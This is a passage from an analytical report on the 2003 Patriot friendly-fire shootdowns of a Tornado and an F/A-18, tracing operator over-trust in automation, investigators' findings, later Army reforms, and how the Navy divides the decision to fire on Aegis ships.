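This is the strongest evidence that the Army's training produced over-trust, because it doesn't depend on the outcome of any one engagement. Someone who doesn't know how a system fails may rely on it the right amount by chance, but can't adjust when conditions change. An operator who knew that Patriot sometimes mistook aircraft for missiles would have had a reason to question a lone missile track that didn't fit anything else in the battle.

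The Army had a program that might have caught the problem, Manpower and Personnel Integration (MANPRINT), which it set up in the mid-1980s to make sure that soldiers could operate new equipment. Early MANPRINT assessments of Patriot concentrated on details such as controls and display symbols, and used questionnaires to ask users for their opinions. These methods were adequate when people operated Patriot by hand, but the assessors kept using them as the system became more automatic. They were then less suitable because questionnaires are a poor way to discover a danger that users don't know about.

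When tests did reveal human errors, officials commonly dismissed them as isolated training issues to fix later, and usually nobody did. Hawley found that the MANPRINT documents on Patriot did not mention the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island or the 1988 incident in which the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, though specialists had widely discussed both as examples of people struggling to supervise complex systems. Hawley also blames his own profession, writing that it missed "the elephants in the middle of the room."

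### The warning of 1992

By his own account, Hawley raised the alarm at least once. In 1992 he was working on automating command and control for the air defense community at Fort Bliss, Texas, home of the Army's air defense school. The project led him to research on how people work with automated systems. He concluded that the Army would run into trouble if it kept to its postwar plan to use Patriot in automatic mode.

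Hawley urged the people who developed the system and its training to be cautious, but says he "got nowhere". To focus the discussion, he wrote a paper, *The Human Side of Automation*, which summarized the research and applied it to air defense. He did not publish it at the time. The project ended late that year, and he moved on to other work.

People began reading the paper only after the shootdowns. Hawley gave it to the senior officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A few days later he saw a copy on the desk of a warrant officer who had been one of the inquiry's main technical specialists. The warrant officer told him the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the 2003 war.

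That compliment deserves some caution because the person who gave it already knew the outcome, and Hawley himself reported it. A general warning that people supervise automation badly can look specific after an accident. To judge Hawley's 1992 warning as a forecast, a reader would want to know which failures he named and whether the same reasoning also predicted accidents that never happened.

Hawley is the main public source on how the Army came to trust Patriot, and he has a personal interest in the account. He had advised against automatic mode before 1984, the Army ignored his warning in 1992, and after 2003 it asked his laboratory to explain what had gone wrong. His field also stands to gain influence if the Army accepts that it neglected human factors. His two accounts also differ in emphasis. In 2007 he wrote that the MANPRINT community "did not raise a red flag", but in 2017 he described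 raising one himself. Both can be true if his paper stayed outside the formal assessments, which would also help explain why it had so little effect.

Other writers give Hawley's account less independent support than they may seem to. Kahn and colleagues reach similar conclusions about Patriot's culture and training, but they draw heavily on Hawley's work. The Army's inquiry is a separate source, although its reports are classified and the quotations from them come from Hawley. The British investigation corroborates one point more strongly, because it found separately that the crew's training had not focused on recognizing false alarms. The best evidence on the early preference for automatic fire is the Army's 1987 manual, which shows that Hawley's story of caution followed by overconfidence is too simple.

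## What went wrong in the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, and what did the Army change?

Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in less than two weeks during the 2003 war in Iraq, killing three airmen. The Army had sent the Patriot batteries to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board, the batteries had no assigned role against aircraft, although they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles aimed at their radars. A crew following its orders could therefore shoot down a friendly aircraft only by mistaking it for a missile or by firing at a missile that was not there.

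### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, two Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado strike aircraft were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. British documents give the date as 22 March because it was not yet midnight in London. The IFF transponder on the second aircraft, ZG710, had probably failed, and the pilot and navigator did not know.

Ground crew had tested encrypted Mode 4 on the Tornado's IFF transponder before the engines started, and it had worked. A British air defense unit that regularly challenged departing aircraft reported no problem, and the navigator checked the switches at the right times. But according to the Ministry of Defence's published summary, the RAF's Board of Inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any IFF challenge during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power supply failure, which did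 not always trigger a cockpit warning. The coalition had a procedure for aircraft without IFF, but the aircrew could have used it only if they had known about the fault.

The Patriot battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on the way from the United States. Its crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery, which had voice and data links to the battalion. The crew could not see the wider air picture. The battery also didn't have the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The RAF board thought the poor connection might have made those codes harder to get.

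The shootdown then took five steps:

1. The Tornado's pilot began descending toward the base, following the published procedures for speed and height.
2. The descent matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. These criteria were very broad because they covered missiles available anywhere in the world, when the RAF board thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.
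3. A symbol on the crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.
4. The crew challenged the track by IFF and got no reply.
5. The crew launched a missile, which hit the Tornado at about 17,900 feet and killed both men instantly.

How long the crew had to think is still uncertain. The ministry's figure was about one minute, and Hawley's was less than ten seconds. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, puts the whole sequence from the computer's classification to the Tornado's destruction at three minutes, which fits the ministry's figure better. Hawley also gave his figure in passing, as an example of how little time crews have against ballistic missiles, whereas the RAF board was investigating this one accident. If the crew did have a minute, they could realistically have waited for the label to change.

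The Patriot crew complied with its rules of engagement. US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the war, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Nobody faced charges or discipline. The RAF board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed the rules among the causes because they were too weak to protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified.

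Those rules allowed a crew to fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defense, and the computer decided which tracks were anti-radiation missiles. The Cove adds that the battery was under "weapons tight", which permits fire at any target identified as hostile. Both orders relied on the computer's labels to protect friendly aircraft, even though they sound restrictive. A crew could make this mistake without being unusually trusting, because the people who wrote the rules had already decided that the label was good enough.

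Some of the missing safeguards would have helped more than others. If the power failure had disabled the whole transponder, loading the Mode 1 codes would have made no difference, because the Tornado could not have answered in that mode either. The RAF board still concluded that the missing codes had made the accident more likely, which makes sense if only part of the transponder had failed. A data link showing the wider airspace would have given the crew evidence that depended less on that transponder. According to The Cove, the other Tornado's transponder was working, so the crew might have noticed that the supposed missile was flying with a friendly aircraft toward a friendly base.

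The RAF board called the crew fully trained, but a 2004 story in *The Times*, now in the AI Incident Database, cited British defense sources who called them inexperienced. Both can be correct if the crew had completed all the required training but the Army required too little.

### The F/A-18

After losing the Tornado, commanders tried to make Patriot safer by having batteries put their launchers on standby. According to Hawley, the system could then stay in automatic mode, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target before the system could engage it.

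On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Nearby Patriot batteries were protecting the Army's 3rd Infantry Division as it advanced toward Baghdad. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the first events, based on a summary Central Command released 20 months later. One battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the battalion's command center, which entered it as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also reported a missile and concluded that it and the troops it was defending were the target. Each report made the operators "increasingly confident" that they were all seeing the same real missile.

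According to Hawley, the tactical director, the officer running the air battle from the command center, then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant to prepare for a possible engagement. But the batteries were in their automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The tactical director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

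Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of one F/A-18, radioed that he had seen two missiles launch. He tried to evade them, but they destroyed his aircraft in less than ten seconds, according to his father, cited in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. White was killed, and the other F/A-18 returned safely to the carrier.

The safeguard failed because the effect of moving a launcher from standby to ready depended on the mode. The move only prepared the launcher in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode, with a target already in the queue, it removed the only thing preventing a launch. Commanders had added a human decision to the process, but the person making it might not realize it was the decision to fire. A clearer design would have separated the order to prepare from the permission to shoot.

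Public accounts disagree about whether anyone ordered a launch. The Washington Post reports that the command center ordered two missiles fired. But according to the passage NBC News quotes, the center ordered the battery to "launch status", two missiles were launched, and "proper procedures for obtaining launch status were violated". This second version fits Hawley's account better. Central Command's summary did not explain which procedures the soldiers had broken.

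It is also unclear what the radars had detected. Central Command concluded that operators at both batteries and the command center had mistaken White's F/A-18 for a missile, and Hawley wrote in 2007 that Patriot had misclassified it. His 2017 account instead describes a false missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer Patriot missile with its own seeker for finding the target at close range. The seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found none and homed in on the F/A-18. Hawley doubts that the crew knew they had hit an aircraft. The Defense Science Board was still hearing an additional assessment of the case in March 2004, eleven months later.

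The two explanations call for different remedies. If Patriot mistook the aircraft for a missile, better recognition of aircraft could have prevented the shootdown. If the missile track came from interference, White's aircraft could have answered every IFF challenge correctly and still been in danger, because the computer had not connected it with the track. The second battery's report would also have been weaker evidence than it seemed, since the same interference could have affected both radars.

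Hawley says that an Army board later recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director for not stopping the engagement. The board thought he had enough evidence after the launch to stop it. Hawley considers the reprimand unwarranted and the board's reasoning an obvious case of hindsight bias. When Central Command published its summary in December 2004, a spokeswoman said that "no disciplinary action was warranted". Someone may have rejected the board's recommendation by then, but neither Hawley nor The Washington Post explains what became of it.

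Hawley's objection is stronger if the missiles took less than ten seconds to reach White, because in that time the tactical director would have had to notice a launch he had not intended, realize that the track was false and abort both missiles. The ten-second figure comes from White's father, who heard it from Navy officials and did not want the soldiers punished.

On 24 March, between the two shootdowns, a US F-16 pilot who believed a Patriot radar had targeted his aircraft fired a missile at the battery. The missile damaged the radar but hurt no one.

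### What did each inquiry blame?

The investigators weighed the same events differently, partly because they were answering different questions. The RAF board wanted to explain the loss of one aircraft, and it named eight contributory factors without ranking them. Five concerned the Patriot battery: its missile criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, isolation from other units, and IFF procedures. The other three were the Tornado's transponder, the planning of routes and airspace, and misleading instructions for aircrew about flying without IFF. Caplin (2004), a British defense minister, likewise told Parliament that the loss had no single cause. The RAF board's findings are more believable because they include British failures as well as American ones. Central Command's press release on the Tornado put more emphasis on the failed transponder.

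The Defense Science Board reviewed Patriot's performance in the whole war and identified three problems. It listed the poor performance of Mode 4 IFF first, and was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix a weakness already familiar from many training exercises. The second was the lack of a shared air picture among Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft, which could leave a Patriot battery "very much alone". The third was Patriot's largely automatic operation, combined with training to trust the software. The Board thought this suited heavy missile attacks, but not a war with few enemy missiles and tens of thousands of friendly flights. It also judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success, so it was not arguing that the Army should do without automation.

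Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Defense Department, said that joint tests in the early 1990s had already revealed problems with communications for telling friend from foe, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

The Army's investigators were harsher about training. In passages Hawley quotes from their classified reports, they called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard" and urged the Army to reconsider how much expertise its operators needed. Hawley refers to several boards, so these criticisms and the proposed reprimand may have come from different people. If the same board made both, it recommended punishing an officer for failing at a task it thought the Army had not prepared its crews to do.

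The Army Research Laboratory, where Hawley worked, started from a question from Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center at Fort Bliss. In 2004 Vane asked how crews could be alert at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He was worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation". He wanted to know how the Army had reached the point where the shootdowns were almost inevitable, and did not want another reconstruction of them.

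Hawley's team read the boards' documents, interviewed people around Fort Bliss and watched crews train. It traced the problem to what it called undisciplined automation. Designers had automated what they could and left the remaining tasks to the operators, without working out what those tasks were or whether a person could do them. The team warned against blaming the crews too much, because engineers, trainers and commanders had made the important decisions years earlier.

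Vane had steered the laboratory toward long-term causes with a question, and the laboratory relied partly on the boards' evidence, so its agreement with them is not fully independent confirmation. The Defense Science Board is a better check because it finished its work in June 2004, four months before Hawley's team briefed Vane. It also recommended giving operators more control and training them on confusing situations that include surprises.

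### How much of this was a failure of trust?

The table separates the findings by the kind of failure they describe.

| Kind of failure | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Rules of engagement relied on the computer's label; training taught crews to fire early and trust the system | Operators treated a second report as confirmation; batteries stayed in automatic mode |
| Equipment and software | Transponder fault without a cockpit warning; missile criteria too broad | False missile track, or an aircraft classified as a missile |
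| Airspace planning | Return procedures ignored the positions and firing arcs of Patriot batteries; misleading instructions on flying without IFF | None in the public accounts |
| Communication | No direct link to battalion; no Mode 1 codes | An order to prepare the launchers set off a launch |

Over-trust was one of several conditions necessary for the Tornado shootdown. A working transponder would have prevented the false label, according to the RAF board, and a direct link to the battalion might have exposed it. Once the label appeared and the crew had no such link, the outcome depended on how readily they believed it. A more skeptical crew could have waited or radioed the neighboring battery. But they could not have known from skepticism alone that the track was an aircraft, and if it had been a missile, it would have hit them while they waited.

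The most harmful trust was probably that of the people who set up the battery's task. They relied on criteria written to cover missiles from around the world, and they let a battery without a full air picture fire based on them. Only they could have fixed this in advance, by narrowing the criteria or tightening the rules for isolated batteries.

Over-trust explains less of the F/A-18 case. The operators did believe in a missile that did not exist, but commanders had already become more cautious about automatic fire, and the tactical director had not meant to let the computer shoot. He misunderstood what his own order would do. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, analyzed the Tornado shootdown with a method that fits this mistake well. Developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, the method attributes many accidents to a mismatch between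 a process and its controller's mental model of it, without assuming that any part has broken. The tactical director thought the system would not fire without permission, but it would fire as soon as it had a launcher available.

Teaching operators to doubt the computer's labels would therefore have addressed only part of the problem. They also needed to know what the system would do after each command, which depends on both their training and the system's design.

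### Taking away the authority to fire

The first big change after the F/A-18 shootdown came from the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units. It barred batteries from firing, even in self-defense, unless the controlling Air Force authority specifically approved the shot. According to Hawley, this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because crews often have too little time to ask for permission when a ballistic missile is incoming. Patriot units fired no more missiles in that war, and luckily the Iraqis launched no more ballistic missiles that Patriot would have had to stop.

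This was a move from over-trust toward under-trust. Patriot had hit or probably hit all nine ballistic missiles it engaged, so a rule that kept it from firing in time gave up a valuable defense. But commanders had just lost two aircraft in less than two weeks and had seen their first safeguard fail. They could not retrain crews or rewrite software in the middle of the invasion, but they could change the rules at once. No missile attack tested the restriction, so how much it weakened the defense is unknown.

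The Defense Science Board instead proposed more operator involvement in the battery itself, supported by displays, software and training. An operator at the console can stop a shot in seconds. A distant headquarters may have a better air picture, but it needs time to receive and answer a request, so requiring its approval may not protect anyone if it decides too slowly or knows no more than the battery. In 2017 Hawley wrote that similar restrictions were still in place and that the Air Force still held engagement authority for any Patriot shot.

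### Repairing the equipment and the crews

Some British fixes had nothing to do with trust. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended challenging and confirming every aircraft's IFF after takeoff, and changing the Tornado's transponder so that every kind of failure set off the cockpit warning. An aircrew that knew its IFF had failed could at least have followed the emergency procedure for it.

In December 2004, the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* listed new satellite radios linking battalion command centers with higher headquarters, better software for identifying and matching tracks, and revised tactics. The radios would help a battalion learn about friendly aircraft, but a battery like the one that shot down the Tornado would still need its own link to the battalion. The Army also praised the soldiers' "extensive training", although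 its classified inquiry had found the training standard too low.

The Army made a more ambitious change by adding a Fire Coordination Center to the battalion's command post, similar in concept to the combat information center on an Aegis cruiser. If it worked, the center's larger team would decide when to fire, instead of the crew in the battery's cramped shelter. Hawley quotes the view that "two people inside a van" could no longer do the job. The center had to show that it made better decisions and could make them in time.

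The Army tested the center together with Build 6, a software upgrade meant to fix many of the problems from Iraq. Hawley's team watched the test unit train from the fall of 2005 to the summer of 2006. The soldiers completed the scheduled training events but did not reach the performance goals. During the test, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too common. Tracks disappeared or were wrongly matched, and units lost their network connections.

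This result was discouraging, but it doesn't prove that the new center was a bad idea. The unit was badly prepared, so nobody can tell whether the equipment, the organization or the soldiers caused the failure. Testers also rewrote parts of the test to work around the unit's weaknesses, which made it even less informative. The Army's evaluators drew the narrower conclusion that the upgraded system required more of its operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for.

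Hawley writes that the request to release the software to units mostly did not address the training problems, and that his team came under "enormous pressure" to support it on the promise of later fixes. Such fixes often did not happen, he explains, because evaluators could inform the responsible commands of a training fault but could not require a plan to correct it. The fault could easily end up with no one assigned to fix it. For an equipment fault, the program manager had to submit a plan, the evaluators followed its progress, and the fault could hold up a release.

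### What Hawley still saw in 2017

By 2017, Hawley thought the most important improvement was that the Army had accepted that Patriot is not always right. The Army had also added oversight to the decisions that lead to a shot. Training included incidents like those of 2003 and taught soldiers how to check the system for evidence confirming or contradicting a track's label. This addressed a central failing of the prewar training.

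But the Army had not made the training much longer, and most of the changes were additions to old courses. Normal career moves still took soldiers from their posts before they became truly proficient. Crews who learn to recognize a repeat of the Tornado incident may still miss an unfamiliar mistake. In tests of new software, incidents like those in Iraq still happened, particularly when events departed from the script and operators met situations they had not practiced.

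Both shootdowns fit Hawley's remark that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado checked the computer's label before firing, but only by repeating the computer's own IFF test. In the F/A-18 case, the system was almost literally fully automated, because the tactical director's order let the computer fire without his knowing it.

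Hawley bases the remark on long experience and gives no measurements to support it. The Army could test it by showing crews a mix of correct and incorrect labels in simulated battles. Crews that rejected the incorrect labels much more often than the correct ones would be adding something to the computer's output. If they approved nearly everything, or rejected both kinds equally often, the system might as well run without them. Hawley was no longer sure what adequate training would mean for people who supervise such systems.

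### Patriot crews in 2025 and 2026

Hawley's account is almost ten years old, and the more recent public evidence is more about how busy the crews are than how well they judge tracks. When he wrote, the House Armed Services Committee already feared that Patriot units were spread too thin, and it ordered a review of training and deployment in its version of the 2017 defense bill, Defense Daily reported. Shephard Media's *Patriot maintenance delays hindering US Army training*, from around 2018, describes a finding by Congress's auditors that late maintenance was cutting into soldiers' training.

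In July 2025, the Army's vice chief of staff, General James Mingus, called Patriot "our most stressed force element". According to The War Zone's *Overworked U.S. Army Patriot Air Defense Force To Grow By A Quarter*, Mingus said that 14 of the Army's 15 Patriot battalions were available and that one had been in the Middle East for close to 500 days. Long deployments give soldiers experience at the console, but they can leave less time to practice rare and confusing cases. The force's planned growth should eventually spread the work more widely, though the Army must first find and train the additional crews.

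In June 2025, a Patriot crew helped defend Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar against Iranian missiles. The War Zone's *Largest Patriot Salvo In U.S. Military History* reports that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the soldiers had heard talk of an impending attack and had orders to point their batteries north. With that much warning, the crew had far more reason to trust a missile track from the north than an isolated track on a quiet night. The engagement is good evidence of the crew's nerve, but it did not test whether they would notice if the system mislabeled a track.

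Being in danger may also affect crews' judgment. In Aviation Week's *U.S. Army's Air Defense Focus Shifts*, Noel Del Real, the senior warrant officer of the Army command responsible for air defense in the Middle East, says that soldiers enter a "high-vigilance, high-focus mode" once they accept that they are the enemy's main target. This is encouraging given Vane's worry about boredom, but the crew that shot down the Tornado also believed it was the target, so such alertness doesn't necessarily make a crew better at recognizing friendly aircraft.

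The Army has been slower to change how it buys air defense systems. Hawley complained in 2017 that developers fixed the requirements early and tested with soldiers late, when redesign was too expensive. In June 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) was still recommending that the Army develop its air defense systems in repeated rounds of design and testing, and the Defense Department agreed. GAO's advice concerns product development in general, but earlier testing would also give the Army more chances to learn what operators cannot do.

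Recent friendly-fire incidents reveal little about Patriot crews. On 1 March 2026, US time, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defenses and said the cause was under investigation. According to AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, later reporting pointed to a Kuwaiti fighter. No full inquiry appears to be public. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reported that an American aircraft shot down a US F-16 in the region on 4 December. The military was still investigating two days later.

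No US Patriot crew is known to have fired in either incident. If the Air Force still has to approve each engagement, even a long record without mistaken Patriot shots would be hard to interpret. It could reflect better crews, better information at headquarters or fewer chances for a crew to make the decision.

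## How does the Navy divide the decision to fire on an Aegis ship?

After the 2003 shootdowns, the Air Force had a distant headquarters, rather than the Patriot batteries, decide whether to fire. On an Aegis ship, that decision normally stays on board. Sailors in the combat information center gather evidence about each contact, and the captain, or an officer acting for the captain, decides whether to fire. In a carrier strike group (an aircraft carrier and its escorts), an admiral can overrule that decision.

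### The people around one contact

Between 10 and 20 sailors are on watch in the center at any time under a tactical action officer, according to Ziezulewicz (2025), in *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships*. Each typically wears a headset with a different circuit in each ear. If an unknown aircraft approached, several of them would examine it:

- The radar systems controller reports its course, speed and altitude.
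- The electronic warfare control officer checks whether its radar emissions match a known type of aircraft.
- The identification supervisor challenges it by IFF and, when ordered, questions or warns it by radio.
- The tactical information coordinator runs the data links, which show how other ships and aircraft have identified it.
- A watchstander known as Red Crown checks the codes of aircraft leaving or returning to the carrier and can talk to their pilots.

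These sources can fail for different reasons. If a jet's transponder is dead, its pilot can still answer the radio and its radar can still reveal what type of jet it is. By contrast, the isolated Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could do little more than repeat the IFF challenge.

A cruiser that coordinates air defense for the strike group has two tactical action officers and two anti-air warfare coordinators, one of each for the whole force and one of each for the ship. In the early 2000s they divided their authority as follows.

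| Action | Who orders or performs it | Approval needed from |
|---|---|---|
| Send a fighter to look at a contact | Force anti-air warfare coordinator | Nobody else on watch |
| Make the final decision on its identity | Force tactical action officer | Nobody else on watch |
| Order a ship in the group to fire | Force anti-air warfare coordinator | Force tactical action officer |
| Fire in the cruiser's own defense | Ship anti-air warfare coordinator | Ship tactical action officer, who must believe an attack is imminent |
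| Launch the missile | Missile systems supervisor | Ship anti-air warfare coordinator |

One officer can order a closer look, but several people must agree before the ship fires. This favors caution, although the approvals aren't necessarily independent checks. If everyone relies on the same mistaken identification, the later approvals delay firing without catching the error.

The shared data link can spread a mistaken identification. A former destroyer commander told Ziezulewicz that someone in the group can impose an identity on a track over the link even if another ship disagrees. This settles disagreements quickly, which is useful under attack, but it can replace a correct identity with a wrong one.

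### What the captain keeps

Montgomery found that Aegis operators regard the decision to use lethal force as part of command. The captain may delegate some responsibilities to the tactical action officers, but the operators believe that a human should always make the decision to fire, and that it should be the captain.

A captain who delegates the decision to fire remains responsible for it. Kevin Eyer, a retired officer who commanded three Aegis cruisers, writes in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, "If you're the captain, you bear ultimate responsibility." After the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two friendly jets in December 2024, Navy investigators held its captain responsible for the decision, though they also found faults in the equipment and the crew, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

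A captain who will answer for a mistaken shot has a strong reason to question a "hostile" label. But the captain will also answer for a missile that hits the ship, so personal responsibility needn't make a captain slower to fire. Eyer recalls that in the 2000s the staff of the Navy's surface forces spoke of "the sacrificial captain", whose punishment let everyone else avoid awkward questions. If he is right, holding one person to account can also leave faults elsewhere in the Navy uncorrected.

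Montgomery objects that the arrangement requires "near-omniscience" of a captain, who may have seconds to judge a crowded sky. This requirement is easier to understand in peacetime, when a mistaken launch could start a war. From 2008 to 2011, for example, the rules of engagement for American ships around the Persian Gulf were called "disciplined restraint". Montgomery served on the bridge of an aircraft carrier under those rules while Iranian speedboats made threatening runs at American ships.

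### Command by negation and forceful backup

Above the captain, the Navy uses command by negation, in which a subordinate acts unless a superior objects. Eyer writes that in a strike group, the admiral or a battle watch captain acting for the admiral follows the battle and can change any action by a subordinate commander. The cruiser captain in charge of air defense is one of these subordinates and doesn't have to ask before firing.

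Command by negation is faster than the Air Force's rule for Patriot. If a crew has 40 seconds left to launch and a request for permission takes 30 seconds, asking uses up three-quarters of the time. Under command by negation, the crew doesn't have to wait for permission, but someone with a wider view can still stop a mistake.

This arrangement also has the weakness of an automatic mode. Much like an operator supervising a computer, the admiral must notice an error and speak in time to stop the shot. The captain can't tell whether a silent admiral agrees with the shot or is busy with something else.

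Subordinate watchstanders have a matching duty, called forceful backup, to challenge a wrong decision, even a superior's. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* explains that in a combat information center, this means questioning assumptions and insisting that the ship hold or cease fire when a contact doesn't fit what the crew knows about friendly aircraft. In its summary of the Gettysburg investigation, the U.S. Navy listed a lack of forceful backup among the causes.

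The duty to speak up is hard to carry out. A junior sailor who has seen the only evidence that an aircraft is not hostile must realize that it matters, contradict a senior officer and get through on a busy circuit. The sailor may also be wrong, and a false objection during a real attack could lead to the loss of the ship. The Navy spreads the job of protecting friendly aircraft across the watch, whereas a Patriot battery gives it mainly to one person in the shelter. This means more people on the ship can catch an error, but each of them may assume that someone else has already spoken up.

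### Choosing the computer's rules

The combat systems coordinator, usually a chief petty officer or a warrant officer, enters the ship's doctrine statements and switches them on and off. Analysts ashore develop the tactical guidance behind these statements, partly from tests and fleet exercises, and the ship's command uses it to tailor how Aegis responds. The captain is therefore answerable for the rules as well as for individual shots, though public sources don't describe how a captain approves a new doctrine statement.

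The rules can be hard to understand in combination. Suppose one doctrine statement labels as hostile any fast, low aircraft that comes from a certain coast without answering IFF, and another recommends firing at hostile tracks within 20 miles. Each looks sensible alone, but together they recommend firing at a friendly jet that returns low and fast from that coast with a broken transponder and comes within 20 miles.

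The Navy has tried to address this with a military specification, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, which requires a description of how the rules a crew enters change the system's automatic reactions. Even so, Montgomery reports that operators distrust Aegis partly because they don't understand how its doctrine statements interact.

The crew must also adjust the radar to local conditions, which in the Red Sea include temperature and sand in the air, the former destroyer commander told Ziezulewicz. False contacts there can look like objects approaching the ship at 780 knots before they vanish. Crews get used to deleting them, and the commander warned that "you could end up dropping a missile." A badly written drop-track doctrine statement could presumably cause a real missile's track to be deleted without anyone deciding to do so.

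An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (2017) argues that good radar performance takes expertise at every level from the radar operator to the captain. As an example, it says the destroyer USS Nitze failed to detect cruise missiles that the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, fired in October 2016. The article suggests that the crew may have set up the radar wrongly or that the captain may have misjudged the threat.

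Ships now get more help with these choices. Defense One's *Shore-based analysts help US warships fine-tune for imminent Red Sea combat* (2025) reports that the crew of the destroyer USS Stockdale used threat analysis from a shore base at least three times in the six to nine hours before entering combat. Janes reported that the captain of another destroyer, USS Carney, credited remote support from technicians and tactics instructors. In 2003, a Patriot battery without a data link had no comparable support.

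### When may Aegis fire by itself?

Auto-Special doctrine statements allow the system to fire automatically. Montgomery writes that Navy doctrine requires a human to approve each engagement, but doesn't cite a Navy document that states this rule or lists its exceptions. The best public evidence is therefore about what crews usually do, and the exact conditions for using Auto-Special remain unclear.

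Paul Scharre, who wrote *Army of None* (2018), a book about autonomous weapons, says in the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre* that he accepts automatic fire against very fast threats as long as a person supervises it and can turn it off. He contrasts this with an imagined case in which a crew switches an Aegis ship to Auto-Special, points it at enemy territory and leaves.

Supervision may not help much when a missile is seconds away, because the crew has no time to examine each track. The main human decision then comes earlier, when the captain accepts the criteria and allows the crew to activate them. Narrow criteria, such as requiring an object to be supersonic, close to the ship and heading directly toward it, would endanger few friendly aircraft. Broad criteria could repeat the problem with Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles.

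Several checks can still prevent a launch, the most physical of which is the keyed Fire Inhibit Switch. When off, it is a strong safeguard, but it doesn't distinguish friends from enemies. It resembles the standby setting commanders used on Patriot after the Tornado shootdown. If an Auto-Special doctrine statement already matched a track, enabling the launchers might release a missile, so whoever turns the key needs to know which rules are active.

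A second check is automatic. According to Eyer, Aegis challenges a target before any missile shot and won't fire if it receives a valid reply in Mode 5, the newer encrypted form of military IFF. The check protects a friendly aircraft only if the aircraft's reply reaches the part of the system that controls the shot. It doesn't protect airliners because they don't carry Mode 5.

Crews also have a routine called "hook and look", in which a watchstander selects a track, checks its details and challenges it again. This can reveal that the system has swapped the identities of a jet and a drone. But the former destroyer commander told Ziezulewicz that repeating the routine is hard with a couple of aircraft and "really hard" with 15. If the second look relies on IFF, a single fault can defeat both the routine and the automatic block.

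### Training and certification

A ship's crew trains in stages before it deploys. The Afloat Training Group runs most of the basic phase, according to the U.S. Navy's *Surface Force Training Manual*, before the crew moves on to advanced training. In the early 2000s, teams from the Navy's Aegis training center also taught cruiser crews to run air defense for a whole group. Finally, a senior command must certify that the ship is ready to deploy.

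The clearest difference from Patriot is the seniority of the people involved in the decision to fire. Montgomery describes Patriot's operators as junior people with limited experience, and Hawley made the same complaint about the Army's staffing. On an Aegis ship, the decision involves the captain, qualified watch officers and experienced chiefs. Aegis crews also handle a greater variety of traffic, which should give them more practice with ambiguous contacts than Patriot crews get while waiting for ballistic missiles.

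Some of Patriot's problems also exist at sea. Hawley found that the Army moved soldiers out of their posts before they became proficient. The former destroyer commander said it was "a miracle" if the same watch team stayed together from basic training to deployment. The Aegis training teams of the early 2000s had limited time and based their scenarios on past experience, so they could miss a crew's weaknesses.

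Eyer is more critical of the present. He claims in his Station HYPO article that the Navy had too few cruisers and carriers to hold one back, so it certified Gettysburg at a level of performance that would have failed in the 2000s. He adds that operators once attended long schools to learn how to repair their systems, but now replace parts without much understanding of the fault. He also writes that the Navy delivers software with known faults that its engineers judge minor, without telling the crew what they are. Similarly, nobody had told Patriot crews before 2003 that their system tended to misclassify aircraft.

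Eyer's article is an opinion piece that relies partly on unnamed sources, so it can't establish how common these problems are. But it shows why a certificate alone is weak evidence of good judgment. The certifying officers could learn more from a test that mixes correct and incorrect labels, like the one suggested for Patriot crews.

### Doubting the IFF and firing anyway

The best-known evidence of Navy skepticism is the training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote, Howard's *Combat systems and weapons department management* (1991). Howard warns that IFF can be faulty and wants more units to check a contact that does not answer it, but he says an officer who is short of time must assume the contact is an enemy.

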